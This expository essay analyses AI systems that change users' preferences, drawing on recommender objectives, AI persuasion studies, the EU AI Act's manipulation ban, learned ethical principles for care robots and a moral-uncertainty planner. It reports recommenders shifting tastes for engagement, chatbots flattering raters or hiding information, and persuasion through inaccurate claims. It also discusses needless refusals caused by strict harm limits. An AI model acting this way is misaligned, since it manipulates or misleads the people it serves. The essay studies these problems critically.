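Designers can also ask users for their objectives directly. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) takes the weights for each person's feed from a survey of that person's values. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) builds feeds from interviews about what people want. In that study, 48% of participants preferred the resulting feed, 29% preferred the baseline and the rest had no preference. When people specified their feed through a structured manual process instead, 33% preferred the result and 28% preferred the baseline, so the way a designer asks seems to matter.

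### What if the system changes the user's tastes?

All these methods take as given the preferences the user has when they click or answer. Suppose a system can show item X or item Y. X is worth 5 to the user before and after they see either item. Y is worth 3 by the user's original tastes, but seeing it changes those tastes so that Y is worth 8.

| Item | Earlier tastes | Later tastes |
|---|---|---|
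| X | 5 | 5 |
| Y | 3 | 8 |

If the two sets of tastes are two objectives, neither item dominates the other. If later tastes have weight v, X totals 5 and Y totals 3 + 5v, so Y scores higher when v is above 0.4.

With equal weights, Y wins by 5.5 to 5. Equal weights aren't neutral, because they give half the total weight to tastes that will exist only if the system shows Y. Putting all the weight on earlier tastes isn't neutral either, because the user could then never acquire a taste they don't already have. The result also depends on the scales, because if a point of later taste is worth only half as much as a point of earlier taste, X wins by 3.75 to 3.5 with equal weights.

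Whether the change is welcome depends on what Y is. Y could be somebody's first opera or their first conspiracy video, and the numbers in the table would be the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) make this point about their main example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if a system shows him some, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more. A different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable, so the structure alone doesn't determine which tastes should count.

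How far ahead the system plans also affects the choice. If it shows the same item n times and scores each showing by the user's tastes at the time, X earns 5n. Y earns 3 the first time and 8 each time after that, or 8n − 5 in total. The system therefore chooses X if it looks only one step ahead and Y if it looks two or more steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, in simple cases with two sets of tastes, a system that plans far enough ahead will change the user if a changed user yields more reward per step than the best the system could get without changing them.

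Planning only one step ahead doesn't prevent all bad influence, though. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users trust the recommendations less later, so a system that plans one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning horizons.

### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a user whose tastes can change. To apply them to X and Y, suppose the system shows one item each evening for ten evenings. Seeing Y once permanently changes the user's tastes, which would stay the same without the system. Showing nothing is worth 4 an evening under either set of tastes.

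| Objective | How it scores an evening | What the system shows |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the user's tastes that evening | Y every evening |
| Final reward | By the user's tastes at the end | Y every evening |
| Initial reward | By the user's tastes at the start | X every evening |
| Natural shifts reward | By the tastes the user would have had without the system | X every evening |
| Constrained real-time reward | By the user's tastes that evening, but the system may not alter how they develop | X every evening |
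| Myopic reward | By the user's tastes that evening, ignoring all later evenings | X every evening |
| Privileged reward | By the tastes the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | By every set of tastes separately, each of which must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | Y on at most five evenings, otherwise X |

Real-time reward resembles what far-sighted recommenders maximise, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. In Bob's case, the first conspiracy video scores −100 and each later one scores +100, so the total is positive by the third. Final reward constrains the system even less, because it ignores what the user thought before their views changed. Chatbots are usually trained on something similar to final reward, since people rate answers after reading them. A chatbot can then earn high ratings by flattering the rater or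 hiding information.

Initial reward doesn't always remove the incentive to change people, although it seems to. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate being one. A system that scores everything by his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there. Initial reward can also lock in bad preferences. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one.

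The constrained objective forbids influencing people, but in most of the paper's examples this leaves inaction as the only acceptable policy. The constraint would also rule out a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change people.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows influence that is "unambiguously desirable". The system must do at least as well as inaction when judged by every set of tastes the user could come to have, and no other policy that passes this test may dominate it. In the example, k evenings of Y score 50 − 2k by the earlier tastes, and inaction scores 40, so k can be at most 5. The rule doesn't determine how many evenings of Y to choose within that limit. It also lets evenings of X offset evenings of Y, as an average constraint would. If the user would have found X without the system, inaction scores 50 and the rule excludes Y altogether.

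The paper concludes that each of the eight either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. This seems right for a rule meant to cover every case, as the examples of the opera and the conspiracy video show. The conclusion is less discouraging for a designer with one product, who may know which changes its users would welcome.

### How persuasive are language models?

The problem matters more if systems are good at changing minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

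AI moved ratings further than every human group did. It beat random online workers by 8.2 percentage points, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. When the same AI coached the debaters, its lead over them shrank but didn't disappear.

The AI's lead in persuasion disappeared when the researchers made it write messages of about 50 words at human speed, which cut its factual claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across people and AI systems, the total number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people's feeling that they had learned a lot.

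Scoring an assistant by how many minds it changes does little to reward accuracy. Adding users' stated satisfaction to the score wouldn't fix this, because people can be satisfied with what they learned even when it is false. Accuracy needs its own score or constraint, and someone other than the user has to check it.

In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could donate any of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased them by 6.6 pence.

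Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was undetectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. One conversation may change little in the long run, but an assistant that talks to its user every day has many conversations. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the researchers told the AI to persuade with information, so the results don't show how well an emotional appeal like option D would work.

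### Can a constraint forbid manipulation?

A constraint against manipulation needs a way to measure manipulation. A designer could measure how far a system shifts people's preferences from where they would otherwise have gone, but good teaching shifts preferences too. Counting false statements is easier, but it misses manipulation that uses only true ones. For example, the home assistant's statement that the user's daughter will be heartbroken about the tablet may be both true and manipulative. Asking people afterwards whether they approve doesn't work either, because people can approve of having been manipulated, as Bob the conspiracy theorist would.

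Hackenburg's limits on length and speed are easy to check, and they reduced the AI's influence. But they work by cutting the amount of information, so they would limit an honest doctor's chatbot as much as a fraudster's.

*Article 5* of the European Union's AI Act combines several conditions. It bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The draft of April 2023, which the law firm Taylor Wessing reproduced in *AI Act* (2023), also required the system to cause a decision the person would not otherwise have made, in a way that caused or was likely to cause significant harm. The final law keeps both conditions in slightly different words. A separate clause covers the exploitation of vulnerable people.

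In the model's terms, the main ban removes x from the feasible set only if

x uses a banned technique, and impairment(x) ≥ a, and harm(x) ≥ h

The table of tastes leaves out the technique and the harm, two facts that help separate the conspiracy video from the opera. But the law gives no numbers for a and h, only words such as "appreciably" and "significant". According to *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and requires a case-by-case assessment. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are not binding. A court can work with standards like these, but a program choosing the next video needs a number or a trained classifier, which somebody has to build and defend.

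The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate. This matters for recommenders, which can learn to shift people's tastes without being designed to, although the word "purposefully" in the ban makes it arguable whether such cases are covered.

The harm condition also makes the ban narrow. An emotional appeal that gets somebody to take a prescribed tablet probably causes no significant harm, so Article 5 probably allows option D. A designer who thinks the assistant shouldn't play on the user's guilt has to add a stricter rule.

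### A limit or a penalty?

When a designer can only estimate how much a system influences people, a penalty may work better than a limit. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained on records of what users saw and chose. The program infers users' preferences from their choices and predicts how a new recommender would change those preferences, so the designer can look for problems before releasing the recommender.

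The designer then needs a standard for which shifts are safe. The paper uses two: the preferences users had at the start, and the "natural" preferences they would have developed if a recommender had shown them items at random. The penalised system maximises

value by current tastes + ν₁ × value by initial tastes + ν₂ × value by natural tastes

where ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. With both set to 1, and natural tastes the same as initial ones, X scores 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 an evening. Once the user's tastes have changed, Y scores 8 + 3 + 3 = 14, so X wins. But if Y created tastes that valued it at 10, it would score 16 and win. A large enough gain in engagement can still pay for changing the user.

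The researchers tested the method on simulated users. They compared systems that planned one step ahead with systems that planned further, with and without the penalty:

| System | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Natural tastes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
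| Long-term, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term system got the most engagement by drawing users towards preferences that made their choices more predictable. The outcome had slightly negative value when judged by the users' initial preferences. The penalty largely prevented this, but engagement fell by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe that loss as slight, though a company might disagree. The researchers also designed the simulated users so that a system would gain by shifting their preferences, and real users may be harder to predict.

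A further test supports using a penalty. In it, the systems trained on the program's predictions instead of on the simulated users. The long-term system without a penalty had a true total of 3.36, but the program estimated it at 7.17, so a rule requiring an estimated total of at least 7 would have allowed it. The program still estimated both penalised long-term systems at about 15, well above both unpenalised ones. A penalty can work with estimates that rank systems roughly correctly, while a limit also needs estimates that are accurate near the cut-off.

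The natural benchmark is harder to defend, because nobody's tastes develop by watching random videos. It would also count a user who came to love opera through good recommendations as having shifted just as much as one who came to love conspiracy theories. The paper presents the benchmark as a cautious starting point that will penalise some harmless systems.

Deception needs a stricter rule than changes in users' tastes. If false claims persuade as well as true ones, a system that is only penalised for lying will lie whenever persuasion is worth more than the penalty. A designer could therefore forbid known falsehoods in every message but only penalise shifts in taste, which are harder to measure and sometimes good. Emotional appeals are difficult to classify because they may contain no falsehoods and leave the user's tastes unchanged.

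## How does the model apply to assistive systems?

Researchers have built robots that face almost the same choice as the invented home assistant in the tablet example. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have worked for years on machines that decide when to remind a patient about medication and when to tell someone the patient has refused it. Like the home assistant, these machines score each option on several values, which the Andersons call duties. But instead of using weights, they rely on a program that learns from ethicists' verdicts how much of one duty a machine may give up for another.

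### A principle learned from four cases

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes two programs. The first, Jeremy, is a utilitarian calculator. Its user rates how pleasant an action would be for each person affected, from 2 to −2, and how likely that effect is, which the program counts as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the results and recommends the action with the highest total. The researchers moved on from this approach because the action with the highest total can be killing one person to save five.

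The second program, MedEthEx, advises a health worker whose patient has refused a recommended treatment. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. MedEthEx scores both options from −2 to 2 on three duties: preventing harm, improving the patient's quality of life, and respecting autonomy. Trying again always scores −1 for autonomy. Accepting scores 2 if the refusal is fully autonomous and 1 if it isn't. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands their situation and is free of outside pressure and of inner obstacles such as pain or irrational fear.

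The researchers trained the program on four cases. In the first, a patient has an infection that will probably kill him, and refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. Accepting the refusal scores −2 for harm, −2 for benefit and 2 for autonomy. Trying again scores 2, 2 and −1. Subtracting the scores for trying again from those for accepting gives −4, −4 and 3. The ethicists' verdict is to accept the refusal. The table gives these differences for all four cases.

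| What the patient refuses, and why | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, for religious reasons | −4 | −4 | 3 | Accept |
| Drug that would ease some symptoms, because of a false rumour | 0 | −2 | 2 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, because he wrongly believes he has no cancer | −2 | −2 | 2 | Try again |
| Simple surgery on a facial growth that has ruined his social life, probably because of depression | 0 | −4 | 2 | Try again |

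The program starts with a rule so general that it covers every case, right or wrong, and tightens it until it agrees with all the verdicts. Writing Δ for a difference in the table, the result for this dilemma comes down to accepting the refusal if

Δautonomy ≥ 3, or (Δharm ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ −3)

and trying again otherwise. In words, the health worker should challenge a refusal only if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or lose the patient a large benefit. Only 18 cases of this dilemma are possible on these scales, and the rule covers the 14 that the program never saw.

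The first condition works like a side constraint, so a fully autonomous refusal stands even if the patient will die. The second condition sets a stricter floor for harm than for benefit, which fits Ross's view that harming someone is worse than failing to help them.

### Could weights have done the same?

Anderson and colleagues say that weights can't express how these duties relate, and the training cases support this. Suppose some set of weights favours accepting the refusal of the antibiotic. The same weights must favour accepting when every difference is half as large, at −2, −2 and 1.5. The chemotherapy case has these same differences for harm and benefit and a slightly larger one for autonomy, so the weights favour accepting there too, but the ethicists would try again.

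This is partly because the autonomy scale puts a considered religious refusal only one point above a refusal based on a delusion, however. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 8 instead of 2, weights of 2 for harm, 1 for benefit and 1.5 for autonomy would reproduce all 18 verdicts. In the antibiotic case, autonomy would favour accepting the refusal by 13.5 points, and the other two duties together would favour trying again by 12. The failure of weights therefore depends on the particular numbers used, and nobody has shown that the steps between those numbers are equally large.

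The learned rule still has a practical advantage. A doctor can ask whether a refusal is fully autonomous and argue about the answer, but would find it hard to say whether 1.5 is the right weight for autonomy.

### From advising a doctor to running a robot

Anderson and Anderson (*Robot Be Good*, 2010) put a principle of this kind into Nao, a small humanoid robot that can bring a patient their medication, talk to them and email an overseer, usually a doctor. The overseer enters the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could do, the most good that taking it could do, and how long the harm would take to occur and the benefit to be lost. The robot updates its scores as time passes. It reminds the patient once reminding becomes preferable to waiting, and emails the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose a considerable benefit.

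This lets the harm score change over time, whereas the table for the home assistant scores each option only once. Suppose that missing the tablet could cause severe harm after eight hours, and that the harm score rises evenly from 0 to 2 over that time. If the assistant calls the carer when the score reaches 1, it has four hours to give reminders first. If the tablet were a vitamin that could only do a little good, the score would never reach 1 and the assistant would never call.

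The robot's principle protects refusals less than MedEthEx's does. The robot must challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare, even if the refusal is fully autonomous. MedEthEx would advise a doctor to accept the religious patient's refusal, but the robot would email the doctor. That may be a reasonable default for a machine that can't judge why somebody has refused, since the patient can still say no to the doctor. But a designer who used the same principle in a device that could do more than send emails would drop the constraint that mattered most in the antibiotic case.

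Later versions choose among more actions. Dennis and Fisher describe a version connected to a simulator for Nao robots, with six actions that include charging itself, reminding a patient and notifying an overseer. This version can explain a choice by reporting how two actions compared on each duty and which part of the principle applied. In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) report running the approach on a real robot as well as a simulated one.

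Other researchers still use the Andersons' dilemma as a test. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) simulates a care robot whose resident hasn't taken their medicine after a reminder, and assumes the robot can detect this with good accuracy. As the pillbox sensor showed, even a small error rate matters when a second reminder could lead to a second dose.

### Testing the principles on ethicists

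Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe a general tool for learning such principles. An ethicist enters cases one at a time, with scores for two actions and a verdict, and GenEth looks for a principle of the form

a is preferable to b if (Δ₁ ≥ v₁₁ and … and Δₖ ≥ v₁ₖ) or (Δ₁ ≥ v₂₁ and … and Δₖ ≥ v₂ₖ) or …

Here Δᵢ is how much better a does than b on duty i, and each v is a lower bound that the program sets.

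GenEth can also reveal that the list of duties is incomplete. If two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, either the ethicist has made a mistake or the scores leave out a difference between the cases. To capture such a difference, the ethicist has to add a duty or use a finer scale. In an example about when a car should take control from its driver, the first two cases need only three duties: avoiding collisions, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. The third case, in which a driver is speeding to hospital with a passenger, adds two more, keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm to people. This partly solves the problem of missing values, but only if somebody thinks of a case that exposes the gap.

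The driving principle, which GenEth learned from only six cases, shows how much can go wrong with so few. Under one clause, an action is preferable if it does at least 1 point better at staying in lane, whatever else it does. Under another, an action is preferable if it does at least 1 point better at preventing harm. If the car must either stay in its lane and hit a pedestrian or leave the lane and miss them, the first clause ranks staying above leaving, and the second does the reverse. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that the principle doesn't cover everything and that more cases would refine it. If an ethicist entered this case, GenEth would have to tighten the first clause.

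To test GenEth's principles, the researchers gave five ethicists 28 questions about medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the system's, and a majority of the ethicists agreed with it on every question.

Those figures make the system look better than it is. About 60% of the questions were cases it had learned from, and one of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with it every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%, and the lowest rate among them was 75%. Rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features more clearly might raise agreement, as the researchers expect, but it would not improve the principle.

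The test also starts from a written description of each case, so it can show that ethicists accept the principle but not that a robot in someone's home would score the situation correctly.

### Planning with several moral theories

The Andersons learn one principle and assume that ethicists agree on it. Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, allow for people who disagree about which moral theory is right. Their planner takes a list of theories and evaluates plans by each theory's own measure. For a utilitarian theory, the measure is expected total welfare. For an absolute ban on stealing, a plan fails if there is any chance that it leads to a theft, and otherwise passes.

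Whoever approves the system ranks the theories in a weak lexical order, where a higher theory has priority over a lower one but two theories can share a rank. A shared rank can express either indifference or uncertainty between them.

When theories of equal rank disagree, the planner uses hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. For each possible outcome of a decision, it checks whether someone looking back could defend the decision given what was known when it was made. Suppose a company can either sell a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If it sells the beauty product, it will regret missing the chance to save lives, but if it does the research and fails, it will have nothing to regret because the risk was worth taking.

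In the planner, a theory objects to a plan's outcome when two conditions hold:

1. Another plan had a possible outcome that the theory rates higher.
2. The theory also expected that other plan to do better.

A plan's "non-acceptability" is the sum, over all the theories, of the probability that the plan ends in an outcome to which the theory objects. An objection doesn't count if a higher-ranked theory prefers the plan. The planner chooses the plan with the lowest non-acceptability.

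The test case is an old puzzle about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he has no permission to take it. In a simple version, a delivery will arrive in two hours, and Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each hour he waits, so his chance of surviving is 16%. If he takes Carla's insulin now, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die. If each death counts as −10, the expected welfare is −8.4 for waiting and −5 for stealing. Comparing only these two plans gives the following results.

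| Theories | Non-acceptability of waiting | Non-acceptability of stealing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare only | 0.84 | 0 | Steal |
| Welfare and a ban on stealing, equal rank | 0.84 | 1 | Wait |
| Ban ranked above welfare | 0 | 1 | Wait |
| Welfare ranked above ban | 0.84 | 0 | Steal |

In the second row, the welfare theory objects to waiting whenever Hal dies, and the ban objects to stealing however it turns out.

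Kolker and colleagues present the procedure partly as an alternative to maximising expected utility, which they think handles risk badly. But with a single utilitarian theory, both methods always choose the same plan. There can be no objection to the plan with the highest expected welfare, because the second condition fails. There is always an objection to a plan with lower expected welfare, because at least one of its outcomes must be worse than some outcome of the best plan. Retrospection therefore changes the decision only when theories conflict.

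It also ignores how much is at stake. An objection about a death counts no more than an equally probable objection about a headache. A designer has to use the ranking of the theories to make the assistant treat a fatal overdose as worse than an annoying reminder.

### What happened to Hal

The experiments used a more detailed version of the scenario. The delivery is 200 minutes away, and Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each ten minutes he goes without insulin. He may be arrested on the way to Carla's house. While searching the house, he can leave a large sum of money, which has a 70% chance of covering the cost of the insulin, or a small sum, which has a 10% chance.

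| Theories | Hal's plan | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's, equal rank | Steal | 0.109 |
| Hal's welfare first | Steal | 0 |
| Carla's welfare first | Wait | 0 |
| Both at equal rank, with a ban on stealing | Steal | 0.237 |
| Both, with a ban on stealing without compensation | Steal and leave the large sum | 0.147 |

Ranking Carla first means Hal must wait at home, because even the smallest risk to her then outweighs his life. This zero tolerance for risk makes lexical priority hard to accept when outcomes are uncertain.

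The ban on stealing raises non-acceptability by a surprisingly small 0.128, mainly because Hal will probably die before he can break it. The figure matches his chance of getting as far as stealing, which requires him to survive two ten-minute steps, with probability 0.4 each, and avoid arrest, with probability 0.8. In the simple version, where the theft was certain, a ban of the same rank was enough to make him wait. At equal rank, an "absolute" theory works like a constraint with a penalty that shrinks as a breach becomes less likely.

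The figure for compensation follows the same pattern. The large sum fails to cover the cost 30% of the time, and 30% of 0.128 is about 0.038, which is the difference between 0.147 and 0.109. The paper lists this run with Hal's welfare ranked above Carla's, but the figure fits equal ranks better.

The choice of rank settles the earlier puzzle about the home assistant and double doses. A reminder has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a double dose. If a ban on double doses shares a rank with the user's welfare, reminding has a non-acceptability of 0.001 and silence has one of 0.999, so the assistant gives the reminder. If the ban ranks first, it never gives the reminder. The method doesn't offer a middle option, such as a ban that tolerates a 1 in 1,000 risk but not a 1 in 10 risk. A designer would have to build that threshold into the theory.

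The planner can also handle an ordinary task with a budget. This is meant to prevent what Kolker and colleagues call positive moral loops, where, for example, a system managing a company's investments gives to charity until the company is bankrupt. The planner discards every plan whose expected cost is over budget, and only then compares the rest ethically. In Hal's case, getting insulin became the goal, each ten-minute step cost 1, and the budget was 18.5. The planner then chose a plan that included stealing even when the ban had the highest rank, and gave it a non-acceptability of 0.

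That zero is misleading because non-acceptability only compares a plan with the alternatives. If every plan within the budget risks a theft, no alternative does better on the ban, so the budget in effect takes priority over it. In the same way, an assistant whose task was to get the tablet taken by nine o'clock could break a promise not to call the carer without recording any objection. It would be safer to check each plan against the absolute rules before applying the budget, and to abandon the task if no plan remains.

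Kolker and colleagues exclude random plans, partly because they think randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. This rules out the random choice between reminders and emotional appeals that a constraint on an average produces. They recommend the planner only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny, since they expect its running time to grow exponentially. The detailed version of Hal's problem had just 286 combinations of situation and time, and the planner solved it in under a tenth of a second.

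### When should an assistant ask?

The Andersons hold that machines shouldn't make decisions on their own where ethicists disagree. MedEthEx only gave advice, partly so that it could pass difficult decisions to its user. How often a machine must do this depends on what counts as disagreement. In the GenEth test, at least one ethicist dissented on 11 of the 28 questions, but the majority always agreed with the system. A robot that acted only when all the ethicists agreed would have handed over 39% of those decisions, while one that needed only a majority would have handed over none.

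It also matters who receives the decision. When the Nao robot emails a doctor, it passes the patient's choice to someone else, which the patient may not have wanted. Asking the patient isn't neutral either. On MedEthEx's scale, going back to a patient who has already refused is "trying again", which counts against autonomy. Asking "Are you sure?" once can be respectful, but by the fifth time it can be harassment, as the score for reminders every ten minutes (C) suggests.

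Language assistants such as chatbots have a similar choice, since they can ask what the user has in mind instead of answering or refusing a request. Asking is most useful when the designer limits the harm of each response, rather than only the average harm as SafeRLHF does, because a limit on each response can make the assistant refuse needlessly when the danger depends on who is asking.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot how to open a locked medicine box without the key. Of these, 990 own the box they are asking about, and the other 10 want somebody else's medicine. If at most 1% of requests may end in harm, the chatbot can answer everyone. If no answer may carry any risk, it has to refuse everyone, including the 990 owners. If it first asks whose box it is, and half of the 10 admit that it isn't theirs, it can help all the owners and give 5 harmful answers instead of 10, but every owner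 has to answer an extra question.

The home assistant can calculate whether asking the user a question is worthwhile. Suppose it knows that the user's weight on health is either 0.4 or 0.7. At 0.4, a single reminder (B) scores 7 and an emotional appeal (D) scores 5.4. At 0.7, the reminder scores 5.5 and the appeal scores 7.2. Let q be the probability that the weight is 0.7. If the assistant gives the reminder without asking, it loses 1.7 points when the weight is 0.7, so asking gains 1.7q points on average.

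Now suppose the question disturbs the user as much as a reminder does, which costs 1 point of autonomy. That point is worth 0.6 if the weight on health is 0.4, and 0.3 if it is 0.7. Asking is therefore worthwhile if

1.7q > 0.6(1 − q) + 0.3q

which holds when q is above 0.3. Above about 0.77, the assistant should make the appeal without asking, because it is then confident enough of the opposite answer. Only between those figures should it ask. The calculation assumes that a point of the total means the same at either weight, so the exact limits matter less than the fact that there are two of them.

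Storing the user's answer changes the result much more than estimating q better would. If the user answers once and the assistant follows that answer for thirty evenings, the gain is thirty times as large and the burden of asking is the same, so asking is worthwhile whenever q is above about 1.2%. The assistant should then ask early, on a quiet afternoon, and ask again from time to time in case the answer has changed, as people's answers about kidney allocation sometimes did.
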